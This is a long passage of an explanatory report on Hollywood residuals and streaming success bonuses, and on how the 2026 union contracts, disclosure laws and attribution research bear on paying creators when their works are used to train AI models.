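Producers can sometimes pay residuals in advance as part of an actor's salary, so a later success may bring the actor nothing extra. The new contract also bans them from prepaying the success bonus in contracts signed from 1 July 2026, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

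### How many titles have qualified

The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit* (2026) reports that Bloomberg, using data from the analytics firm Digital i, found that 4.4 per cent of the streaming shows released in 2025 qualified. About 7 per cent of Netflix's releases qualified (26 of 350), compared with 1.5 per cent of Prime Video's (5 of 337).

An earlier estimate was more than three times as high. In *14% of Shows Would Have Qualified for the WGA’s Success-Based Residual*, a former streaming executive who writes as the Entertainment Strategy Guy applied the formula to programmes released between January 2021 and June 2023, before the bonus existed. Of the 294 eligible shows he counted, 34 would probably have qualified on data from the ratings company Nielsen, or 11.6 per cent. He thought another eight from Paramount+, Peacock and Apple TV+ probably would have too,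 which raises the share to 14.3 per cent.

The 14 and 4 per cent figures were calculated from different totals, so the fall between them doesn't show that hits have become rarer. The Entertainment Strategy Guy counted only scripted, mostly American series made for streaming. He also left out films and returning series, since Nielsen does not separate viewing by season. That gave him 294 shows from all the services over two and a half years. The Digital i data has 687 releases in one year from Netflix and Prime Video alone, very likely including many that the writers' contract doesn't cover. *Squid Game*, for instance, is a South Korean production, so it could not earn the writers' bonus however many Americans watched it. The 4.4 per cent figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of the odds for an eligible series.

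Both figures are also estimates by people who could not see the services' logs, and one case suggests that such estimates can be substantially wrong. Variety's *Flaws in Guilds’ Success-Based Streaming Residual Already Clear* used data from the research firm Luminate to examine releases from the first half of 2024. It put the audience for Peacock's comedy *Ted* at about 14 per cent of the service's 24 million subscribers, well short of the threshold. But the Writers Guild's magazine lists *Ted* among the series whose writers have received the bonus. The magazine doesn't give the season or year, so the payment may have been for later viewing. If it was for the same 90 days, Luminate's figure was at least 30 per cent too low.

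The magazine article, Written By's *Streaming Bonus Gain Comes to Top-Viewed Shows*, is the closest to an official list. It names 25 series and two films, among them *Bridgerton*, *Fallout*, *Severance* and *The Pitt*, but doesn't give the total paid. Fortune (2023) reported that the actors' bonus arrangement would provide $40 million a year, or $120 million over the three-year contract, and Low gives $40 million as the union's upper estimate. Neither the unions nor the studios seem to have published how much the bonuses have paid.

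The writers' share is probably modest. If all 31 qualifying titles at Netflix and Prime Video in 2025 had been ten-episode seasons of one-hour drama under the writers' contract, their first-year bonuses would have totaled about $5.1 million. Any films or half-hour comedies among them would lower that total, and qualifying titles on other services would raise it.

### What the unions and their members can see

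The Writers Guild receives viewing data under a letter attached to the 2023 contract. Within 90 days of the end of each quarter, each big service must give the guild the running time of every high-budget programme made for the service, the hours watched in the United States and Canada, and the hours watched elsewhere if it has that figure.

No more than six people at the guild may see these figures, and each has to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may share only industry-wide summaries that can't be used to identify a programme, writer or service. So the guild can know how many hours people spent watching a writer's series, but it isn't allowed to tell the writer. McNulty (2023), in *WGA Deal*, called the promised transparency "a bit of a mirage" for this reason. A service can still publish figures itself, as Netflix did for *Bird Box*.

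In practice, a writer learns little more than whether the series qualified. The writers of *Bridgerton* heard from the guild's residuals department that their third season had earned the bonus before the cheques came. Giovanna Sarquis, who worked on *Griselda*, told the magazine that she hadn't expected her series to qualify until her cheque arrived. A writer who gets no cheque can't tell whether the series reached 19 per cent or 2 per cent, and the difference could matter a good deal when the writer negotiates the next job.

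Even the six people at the guild cannot reproduce the calculation exactly. The bonus depends on views in the 90 days after release, but their figures cover calendar quarters. The two periods coincide only if a whole season comes out at the start of a quarter. The letter also doesn't require the services to disclose their subscriber numbers, which the formula uses too.

If the guild disputes a result, it and the service choose an outside auditor together and split the cost. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement that the service has approved, examines the records and reports only whether the title qualifies. The guild has no right to learn the hours, the subscriber count or the percentage from this audit, and the contract gives it no other way to check the bonus. It can separately request an audit of the quarterly figures, but must pay the full cost.

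These terms are weak compared with the right actors had in the 1950s to inspect a producer's books, but they probably protect writers against a simple false denial that a bonus is due. A service that wrongly refused a bonus would risk being caught by an independent auditor, and the guild's quarterly figures should be good enough to show which cases are worth disputing.

The 2026 negotiations changed the size of the bonus much more than they changed access to the data. The writers' contract renews the data letter until 2030 without listing any amendment to it. The more detailed reporting that writers won this year covers revenue, not viewing. Actors have had similar terms on viewing data since 2023, when the services agreed to provide hours and running times in confidence, Fortune reported. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, listed "data transparency" among the issues the 2026 agreement addresses,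 but TheWrap's account of its terms doesn't mention any new right to see viewing figures.

### The arguments over fixed pay and secrecy

The studios defended the fixed residual partly by arguing that it was already generous and rising. In May 2023 the AMPTP, which bargains for studios and streaming services, said that the previous contract had raised streaming residuals by 46 per cent from 2022, and that many writers had only just begun to receive the increase. It put the residual for a one-hour episode on Netflix or Amazon at $72,000 over three years, $99,000 over five and $114,000 over seven.

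The payments in those totals also shrink quickly, from an average of $24,000 a year for the first three years to $13,500 for the next two and $7,500 for the two after that. The equivalent total for the first three years is now $89,370, about 24 per cent higher.

Fixed pay also fits the services' early approach to the business, which The Daily Upside describes as offering large sums up front instead of pay that depended on success. Fixed pay makes the service's costs predictable, and the writer is paid even if the programme is unpopular.

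That second advantage is easy to overlook when discussion focuses on hits. Suppose two one-hour Netflix episodes each earn their writer $89,370. If the same total were divided by viewing, and one episode had nine times the audience of the other, one writer would get $160,866 and the other $17,874. Since most programmes are not hits, dividing the same budget strictly by viewing would probably leave most writers worse off. The unions chose to keep the fixed residual and ask for additional money when a programme does well.

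The unions complained that secrecy distorted the bargaining itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Why the war over streaming data is at the heart of Hollywood’s strikes* (2023) quotes the objection that when only one group has the figures, it makes for "a very one-sided conversation". During the writers' strike, the AMPTP offered the guild confidential quarterly reports of minutes viewed, which it called "unprecedented data transparency". It said the guild could use them to develop proposals for restructuring streaming residuals in future. The final contract's terms on viewing data are close to that offer. The guild has received such reports since, and the 2026 contract raised the residual amounts but kept their structure.

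The contract describes the data as "particularly sensitive" but doesn't explain why it should be secret. The obvious explanation is commercial, since competitors would like to know which programmes keep subscribers, and the agent of a writer with a proven hit could ask for more money. Avoiding such requests is a reason for a service to want secrecy, but it's hard to see why a writer should accept it.

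### What would carry over to AI

Streaming services record how many hours each title is watched, so they could pay writers based on viewing. The Daily Upside, citing Bloomberg, reported that Netflix, Apple and Amazon were considering pay for stars that would take viewing time into account. The basic residual ignores viewing because the contract doesn't require companies to pay on it. Similarly, a law that only required AI companies to log their outputs would not get any creator paid. The law would also have to require payment based on the log and give someone outside the company the right to check it.

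Even then, a threshold like the 20 per cent rule couldn't be applied to individual works, because an ordinary log of AI outputs doesn't show which works contributed to them.

The subscriber factor doesn't have that problem. An AI company that paid a flat yearly fee for each work, as advertisers do, could pay a higher rate if it had more subscribers. But the number of works would make even small fees expensive. Paying $10 a year for each of ten million works would cost $100 million a year, and a creator with one work would receive only $10 of it.

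The yes-or-no audit might be more useful for AI than for television. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. An auditor bound by confidentiality could search the data for a particular novel and report only whether it was there. If inclusion earned a fixed sum, the novelist would not need to know anything else. However, the company would have to keep a complete copy or list of what it trained on.

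## Hollywood's 2026 contracts: residuals for digital replicas, talks about training

In 2026 the writers', actors' and directors' unions all signed new four-year contracts with the studios. These unions built the residual system and the studios already pay residuals, so the negotiations were a good test of whether residuals could extend to AI training. All three unions won the right to be told about certain training licences and to discuss payment, but none of the contracts sets a rate. Actors won residuals for some digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice.

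### Notice and a meeting

The WGA memorandum of agreement requires a company to notify the Writers Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to an outside firm to train a commercial AI system and receives payment for the licence. The guild can then request a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause came out of the guild's Proposal No. 39, on generative AI. The memorandum records only what the companies accepted, but the mention of remuneration suggests that the guild brought up payment and got a promise to discuss it.

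The studio must notify the guild when it "grants" a licence, so the guild may hear about the deal only after the studio and the AI company have agreed a price. The clause sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't require it to name the scripts, the buyer or the sum. The discussion is subject to confidentiality agreements, so guild staff may learn figures they can't pass on to the writers, as with streaming data. If the studio then offers nothing, the clause doesn't oblige it to do more, although the guild keeps its right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the contract's AI provisions.

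It is also unclear whether the clause covers finished films and shows or only their scripts. The WGA summary for members refers to scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause refers only to "literary material", and the contract prevails if the two conflict. A company training a video model would want the finished film more than the screenplay. A studio could argue that licensing the footage doesn't trigger the clause, though the guild clearly thinks it does.

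The same agreement is much more exact about foreign television sales. When a company first sells a drama made for streaming to free television abroad, the writers are entitled to a fixed residual of up to 35 per cent of the base. The companies wanted to replace this with 1.2 per cent of revenue. Under the compromise, the fixed residual rises or falls with foreign receipts. A half-hour episode earns half of it if those receipts are $140,981.25. Both sides have decades of experience with foreign television sales and very little with training licences. The memorandum doesn't explain why it has no training rate, but the studios may have been unwilling to commit until 2030 to a price for something they had rarely sold.

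### Training that falls outside the clause

The actors' clause is almost the same, according to the Association of Talent Agents. It applies only if several conditions hold, and each excludes some kinds of training.

First, the producer must have granted a licence. If an AI company copies films without permission, the clause gives the actors nothing, and they usually can't sue for infringement themselves because the studio owns the copyright. The directors' union can't enforce the studios' copyrights either. Its president, Christopher Nolan, said in November that the guild was focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights" (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*).

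The licence must also go to a "non-affiliated third party". A studio therefore owes no notice if it trains its own model on its own films or supplies them to a sister company. The writers' clause has the same condition, and the writers' agreement covers Amazon Studios and Apple Development, whose parent companies both develop AI models. Amazon could train a model on its own series and sell the public access to it without telling the guild. The training clause has no equivalent of the estimated licence fee on which Netflix owed residuals for *Bird Box*.

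A third condition is that the producer receives compensation, so a studio that gives its films away for training has nothing to report. It is less clear whether the condition covers a studio that trades footage for free use of an AI company's software. The writers' version refers to compensation "to be paid to the Company", which a studio could interpret as money only.

Finally, the AI system must be public-facing and commercially available. That excludes a model that an AI company builds from a studio's library for the studio's own staff, as well as one that the developer keeps for internal use. The writers' version also requires the training to be for "creating new outputs", so a system that only labels scenes or recommends films wouldn't count.

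The remaining case is most like an ordinary sale, with an outside company paying for a studio's films and using them in a product that anyone can buy. The studio knows which films it licensed and how much it received, so it could easily calculate a payment if the contract required one. But the models most likely to replace a studio's own writers and actors may well be the ones it uses in-house. Writers have some protection here because their guild can ask each company to meet at least twice a year about its use of AI in developing and producing films and programmes, but those meetings don't give writers any right to payment either.

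Actors approved the deal even though it set no rate for AI training. It won 91.42 per cent of the ballots returned, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

### The directors' version

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) reached its agreement last, on 9 June, and DGA (2026) announced its ratification on 26 June. Studios must notify the guild if they license a director's work to train a generative system to create new work, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, a trade report, adds that the studios agreed to meet the guild and "bargain" over any compensation that may be due.

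If the contract does say "discuss", the word could matter, because a duty to discuss may require less than a duty to bargain. American labour law requires an employer with a duty to bargain to do so in good faith, though it doesn't have to reach agreement. But the trade report describes the term as consistent with what the writers and actors had agreed, so the difference may be only in the report's wording.

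The directors' other gains on AI mostly concern control. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarises the new rule as "footage is footage", meaning the director is in charge whether a scene comes from a camera or a computer. The studios will also fund a programme to teach members to use AI.

### Could a training licence already earn residuals?

If an AI company pays a studio to train on a film, the film's writers might argue that the payment is ordinary licensing revenue and that they are already due their usual 1.2 per cent of it.

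The contract's structure makes this argument hard to support. Its residual formulas cover particular markets in which somebody shows the film to an audience, such as television reruns, pay television and subscription streaming, but training doesn't show the film to anyone. The new rules on reporting revenue by market don't mention AI. The words "remuneration, if any" also suggest that the two sides did not think an existing formula settled the matter.

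The guild could reply that "if any" leaves the question open, and that a studio shouldn't escape residuals by selling a film to a new kind of customer. Writers are already paid for some uses other than showing the original programme, such as sequels and the reappearance of their characters in later episodes. But the guild negotiated these payments separately, for specific uses, just as writers and actors had to strike in 1960 to get residuals for films on television. The studios' reading therefore looks stronger to me, although an arbitrator could disagree.

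The employers' law firm Jackson Lewis also treats payment as unsettled. Its *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* lists matters unions are watching, including whether training on existing works warrants "bargaining, notice, or compensation".

Even if writers won the argument, the sums might be small. If a studio licensed 1,000 films for training for $50 million and divided the fee equally among them, each film would account for $50,000, and at 1.2 per cent its writers would share $600. If the fee were a single payment for permanent use, they would get nothing more, however long the AI company sold the model. The studio could also assign more of the fee to some films than others, and outsiders would have no obvious way to show that the division was wrong.

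### Why replicas can earn residuals

The actors' contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica. An employment-based replica copies a performer the producer has hired. The producer may make it by scanning the performer or, as the new contract makes clear, from footage shot for the film. An independently created replica is one the producer didn't make, such as one the performer already had.

The earlier contract required producers to get a performer's consent for an independently created replica and to contribute to the union's benefit funds, but it left the fee to negotiation. Under the 2026 terms, the producer must pay at least an actor's day rate, plus residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance.

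A producer that uses an actor's replica in one scene of a television series knows whom to pay because it had to get the actor's consent, and the contract sets the rate. When the episode reruns or moves to a streaming service, the studio already has to record that for the rest of the cast. The actor or the union can watch the episode to confirm that it includes the replica. The payment doesn't depend on how many times the producer ran the software or which recordings went into the replica.

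Residuals work for digital replicas because the performer and the production can both be identified. Under the contract, only the performer whom the replica depicts receives the residual, although the software that produced the scene may have been trained on recordings of thousands of other people.

If a producer transfers a digital replica to another company, the producer remains responsible for the contract's replica rules unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably refuse. These terms closely resemble the assumption agreements that buyers of films sign. The training clause, by contrast, doesn't require an AI company to promise the actors anything.

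The contract also gives performers more power to refuse the use of their replicas. At present a producer can use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking, but will need the actor's consent for films that start shooting from July 2027. During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that requires the performer's consent and that the performer could refuse to do in person.

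Advertising performers have a stronger position on AI training than film and television actors. Their 2025 contracts forbid training AI on performers' data without consent, according to SAG-AFTRA, so they can ask for payment in return for agreeing. Film and television actors have only their union's right to a meeting after the studio has granted the licence. Advertisers that generate a performance with a replica must pay one and a half session fees, or $1,282.80 at the current on-camera rate for a main performer, plus the usual holding and use fees.

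### The "Tilly tax"

The actors' union also considered a charge on what the contract calls "synthetics". A synthetic is an AI-generated character that takes a human role and looks like a real person, but isn't recognisable as anyone in particular and doesn't have a human voice actor. The charge became known as the Tilly tax, after the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood. Fortune (2026) reported that it was meant to make synthetics cost as much as real actors. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told a labour conference in March that economic incentives had to "drive work for humans".

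TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes how the charge was expected to work. A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role, so it would save nothing on the actor's pay. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter for the AMPTP.

The Tilly tax would have avoided the attribution problem. The countable event would have been one role in one production, and the amount would have come from existing pay rates, so nobody would have needed to know whose performances had trained the system. The tax would have been due even if the developer had never used a recording of a union member, so it would have compensated for what Kaufman calls technological replacement, not for training.

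Instead, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The comparison includes digital replicas, so a producer also has to show that the synthetic performer adds something a replica of a real actor couldn't. The producer must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule.

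If a producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these may exceed what a human would have earned for the role. A producer that follows the rules still has to bargain with the union over the synthetic performer, but it owes no set amount. The advertising contracts may go further, since SAG-AFTRA says they "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", which is what the Tilly tax was meant to do in film and television.

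## What could be counted as a use when a model is trained

The 2026 contracts let Hollywood's unions discuss payment for training but don't specify what would be counted. Television contracts can count runs because every broadcast has a date and a channel. Training is a series of steps spread over months or years, and a negotiator could reasonably define any of several steps as the use. Following an imaginary novel through those steps shows how much the choice matters.

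### One novel, from copying to later models

The developer first needs a copy. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors against the company that makes the AI model Claude, showed how one developer got its books. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of printed books, which it took apart and scanned. It trained on some of these files and kept others in case they proved useful later, so a novel in a developer's library hasn't necessarily been used to train a model. The developer knows which books it downloaded and scanned, but an author may have to sue to find out.

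Next the developer cleans the collection. Software removes duplicates, including near-copies such as a second edition, and any material it rates as poor. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists both steps for the public datasets behind that model. A novel can be lost at this stage, or two copies can survive because one is a clean e-book and the other a bad scan, and outsiders cannot see when either happens.

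The training program then works through what remains. Developers can set it to go through some material more than once, usually because they consider that material especially useful. Below, a "reading" means one pass through one copy of the novel. The developer's settings show which collections the program used and how many passes it made. They don't necessarily identify the novel, which may be one untitled file among billions.

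The model's release is the first step the author can see. After that, the company can log every request the model answers, but the novel doesn't appear in the log either. The company also decides whether to publish the total number of requests.

New models are often trained from scratch. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, and it says the same of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). A developer that kept its copy of a novel can train each new model on it without obtaining it again. The novelist sees each release but can't tell whether the novel was in the training data.

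The novel can also affect a model whose developer never used the file. In "distillation", a developer has one model write many answers and trains a second model, often smaller and cheaper, to imitate them. Some of what the first model learned from the novel may pass to the second. Large models are also trained on AI-generated material. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A search of that material for the novel would probably find nothing, even if the older models had been trained on the book.

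### Four ways to count

Suppose two copies of the novel remain after the cleaning. The developer trains three successive models on the collection, with two passes each time, and the models together give ten billion answers. The novel could then be counted as used once for its inclusion in the collection, three times for the training runs, 12 times for the readings (two copies, two passes, three models), or as many as ten billion times for the answers.

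Any of these units can produce the same payment if the parties adjust the rate. The table shows the rate for each unit that would earn the author $100 in total. The last column shows what the author would earn from a fourth model if the developer removed the duplicate, made a single pass and sold another ten billion answers.

| Unit | Count | Rate that pays $100 | Extra pay from the fourth model |
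|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1 | $100 | nothing |
| Training run | 3 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Reading | 12 | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Output | 10 billion | a millionth of a cent | $100 |

The simplest option is payment per inclusion, a single fee for each work in the training data. A developer can reduce the bill only by leaving works out, which is easy to do with a novel it doesn't much need. The fee is in effect a buy-out, because the author gets nothing more however many models follow. The fee for a haiku is also the same as for an encyclopaedia unless the parties agree on a scale of rates, and people would be tempted to publish one book as many short ones.

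Payment per training run pays the author each time the company builds a new product from the old work. A developer could avoid paying by continually updating one model instead of starting afresh, so the contract would have to define a new model. It could start from the definition of "substantial modification" in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), a disclosure law. The definition covers updates that materially change what the system does or how well it performs, including retraining and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material. Developers also train many experimental models that they never release. Counting only released models would be easier to check, but it would exempt models a company keeps for its own staff.

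Payment per reading is the weakest of the four, though it looks the most like payment per airing. If the developer in the example removed the duplicate and made only one pass, the 12 readings would fall to three and the author's payment would fall from $100 to $25, possibly without making the models any worse. Developers already remove duplicates for their own reasons, so an author's income would depend on how well their software caught them. A widely pirated novel would also earn more than an equally good one that nobody had pirated.

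Weighting by length doesn't help much. The Senate committee cites a report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, trained on about 10 trillion words. A 100,000-word novel would be a hundred-millionth of that total. If the developer divided $100 million among works by length, the novelist would get $1, and so would the writer of any other book that long, regardless of its quality.

Payment per output rises with the product's success, and a developer can't easily reduce the count without losing customers. It could dispute what counts as one output, since an AI agent may generate thousands of intermediate steps before it delivers a single result. The larger problem is that the count is the same for every work in the training data. If each of the ten billion answers is a use of the novel, it's also a use of every other book, blog post and recipe in the data. The count can therefore be used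 to set the size of a payment pool but not to divide it, and the company's revenue would be a more direct basis for the size. Dividing the pool by contribution requires estimating each work's influence, and researchers have proposed several methods for doing so.

### Does the use happen once or at every output?

*Copyright in the Age of Generative AI, Part III* and HitRecord's plan already differ on when the use takes place, a question that underlies the choice of unit.

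The argument for counting training as a single use is that the developer needs the novel only during training. It could delete every copy afterwards without changing the model's answers. Courts have also begun to consider training separately from what comes after. In *Bartz*, the judge accepted training as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but said that authors could bring a different case if Claude's outputs infringed their books. The judge also ruled separately on Anthropic's stored copies, rejecting the idea that it could keep everything it had copied "forever with no accounting". This supports treating acquisition, training and output as different events, but the authority is limited, since in June 2026 the Senate committee's staff knew of only three cases in which a trial court had ruled directly on training.

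One argument for counting every output as a use is that a trained model earns nothing until people use it, so a single payment made beforehand can't reflect how well it sells. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, prefer royalties to one-time licences for music because the creator's income then grows with the platform's. Residuals are a precedent, since actors receive them for reruns without doing any new work.

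The comparison with reruns works for the actor's labour but not for what the audience receives. A rerun contains the actor's recorded performance, and without it there is nothing to broadcast. Deng and colleagues draw the same distinction between a streaming service, which plays a specific song, and a music model, which combines what it took from many. They define a song's influence on an output as how the output would have changed if the developer had trained the model without the song. Similarly, leaving a typical novel out of a language model's training would often change a typical answer too little to notice. But a model that reproduces a page of the novel word for word has delivered an identifiable work, much as a broadcaster does.

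A model may hardly change if one novel is removed from its training data, but it would write much worse fiction without any novels. A removal test that finds no effect from each novel therefore doesn't show that the novels contributed nothing. If ten people push a car that any eight of them could move, the test puts each person's contribution at zero because the car still moves when one leaves, even though it would stop if all ten left. The argument for continuing payment is therefore much stronger for novelists as a group than for any one of them, and it supports a common fund more than a separate account for each book.

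Technical proposals for paying creators also leave open what counts as a use. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025), a plan for automatic licensing, allows both for payments triggered by an event, such as the download of a dataset, and for payments for the works that most influenced an output. It describes the second kind as an open research problem for datasets with billions of items. *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), by the law firm Venable, notes that some companies call detailed attribution unrealistic.

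Advertising contracts suggest a yearly fee, due for as long as a company sells the model, which would fall between a single payment and payment per output. A developer could avoid later fees through distillation, by paying for one year of a large model, using it to train a small one, then withdrawing the large model and selling only the small one. A contract could close this loophole by treating the small model as if it had been trained on every work used to train the large one. That would overpay authors whose work had less influence on the small model, but the alternative is to measure how much influence remained.

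### Hidden facts and unknown ones

AI companies already have much of the information that a payment scheme needs. They can log which files they trained on, how many passes they made and how many answers they sold. Elon Musk's company xAI went to court to keep its datasets confidential, arguing that they are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A confidential audit could still check the datasets without making them public.

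A disclosure rule can't reveal how much the novel contributed to the model, because the developer doesn't know either.

A developer may hold a novel without realising it, because someone posted the text on a website and a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, collected it with millions of others. Searching the data would settle the question, if the developer kept it. When researchers at two California universities used the state's privacy law to ask companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft about training data, none of the replies addressed the question, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

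### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a summary of the system's training data covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of items in them (which can be a rough range), whether any are under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it first used them. The summary need not list individual works. The law also defines training to include testing, so a summary may cover material that never changed the model's weights.

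Training data disclosures can be very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions trillions of tokens and data that "may be protected by copyright", but it doesn't name a dataset, so a novelist can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their novel.

xAI is challenging even this much disclosure in court. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the lawsuit continues, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Claims Journal, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so the duty remains in force. California's lawyers have defended the law partly by arguing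 that it requires only high-level descriptions, which makes it harder to argue later that the law entitles authors to more.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a public summary of training content for each general-purpose model, although models with identical content can share one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to name their large public datasets and to list the websites they crawled, or at least the top 10 per cent by amount of content. Developers need only say whether they licensed material from publishers and other owners, and what types of media the licences cover. They needn't give the exact mix of sources, so an author can't work out how many passes the program made over their work.

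The Commission decided against requiring a list of works because the Act calls for a "summary" and because it wanted to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deficient summary, but it won't check whether a particular work is in the data. For websites the summary doesn't list, the Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a given site. A novelist whose book is on a huge document-sharing site could then learn that the site was scraped, but not whether the book was.

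A novelist who reads OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra will find only one named dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI fills in the template's list of websites with categories, such as legal resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". The summary also names the older models that generated some of the training data, so the novelist could look for their summaries, but some of these are missing. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tally by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but none for two others.

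Developers now publish more summaries, but the detail in them has improved less. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January. Their lab has since found 80, and it lists another 46 models that it thinks should have one. When enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most developers cited Common Crawl without saying which version, although that detail alone would let an author search the same archive. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a much smaller developer, has an A+ for both, so the template allows a good summary.

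### The bill that would have given authors an answer

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have come much closer to what a payment scheme needs. It would have let a copyright owner give a developer the registration numbers of works and ask whether it had used them for a particular model. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data, using methods that could recognise cropped pictures and excerpts as well as exact copies, and to send back a list of the works it found. If the developer still failed to answer after a warning, the owner could have sued for $1,000 per day of delay or actual damages, whichever was higher.

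SAG-AFTRA was one of the bill's sponsors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI opposed any such duty and pointed to its growing cooperation with copyright holders. *Oppose letter on A.B. 412* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, warned that the bill could reduce access to AI systems and argued that copyright owners could already go to court, citing more than 100 American lawsuits against AI companies. Lawsuits can reveal training data, as *Bartz* did, but they're an expensive way for one novelist to find out whether a book was used. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it has not become law.

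The bill would have provided the count needed to pay by inclusion or by training run, because each answer a developer gave concerned a particular model. It wouldn't have revealed the number of readings, or the influence of a novel that reached the model only through another model's outputs. The bill also left gaps that a payment scheme would have to fill. Developers would have had to keep the requests they received but not the training data itself, so one that had deleted its data would have had little to search. Only copyright owners could have asked, and for most films the owner is the studio, not the actors whose union sponsored the bill.

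### Testing for a work from outside

Without the developer's help, an author can look for indirect evidence, for example by searching datasets that AI developers are known to share. *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* (Currier, 2026) quotes Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who found four collections of songs circulating among developers, the largest with 12 million tracks. A musician who finds one of their songs there knows that developers could easily have obtained it, but not whether a particular company trained on that collection or removed the song first.

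Another method is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues the passage word for word. A long, accurate continuation of an obscure page is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though it may have come from a review or fan site that quoted the page rather than from the book. A failure to continue the passage proves very little, because models don't reproduce most of what they train on and companies add filters to block such reproduction.

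A subtler approach, the "membership test", uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each next word. If they are unusually high for the novel's exact wording, the model may have been trained on the novel. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because clichés and famous quotations also score highly. The best comparison would be with similar pages that the author wrote but never published. Many commercial services don't show outsiders the probabilities.

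Comparing finished outputs with existing works requires less access. Complete Music Update (2026) describes a system that can estimate the sources of AI-generated music this way when the developer won't cooperate, but notes a "fairly big" gap between the headlines and what the research demonstrated. Resemblance is also an unreliable measure of influence. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, it identified the few recordings that most influenced an output but was a poor measure of how much the rest did.

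Even a fairly good test for whether a work was used in training would be a poor basis for payment. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 of 10,000 novels, and a test detects 60 per cent of the novels used but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 600 novels correctly and 450 incorrectly, so 43 per cent of the payments would go to the wrong authors, and 400 authors with a valid claim would get nothing. Such a test could still justify asking an auditor to search the developer's files, much as an actor's own record of a broadcast gives the union a reason to question the studio.

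## Estimating how much a work influenced an output

HitRecord's plan depends on estimating how much each training work contributed to an output, which researchers call training data attribution. Current methods detect real effects, but in the tests published so far, their estimates are too noisy to set royalties for most individual creators.

### Contribution as a comparison between two models

The usual definition, which Deng and colleagues apply to songs, compares the actual model with a second one trained without the work. It subtracts the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give an output:

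contribution = log P(output, full model) − log P(output, model without the work)

Suppose a model gives a sentence a probability of 12 in a million, and the same model trained without a certain novel gives it 10 in a million. The novel's contribution is the natural logarithm of 12/10, or about 0.18. It would be zero if removing the novel made no difference, and negative if removing it made the sentence more likely.

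Logarithms are convenient because they turn products into sums. A model produces text or music one piece at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. With logarithms, a song's contribution to a generated melody is the sum of its contributions to the individual notes, so a company could calculate royalties for a short clip as easily as for a whole track.

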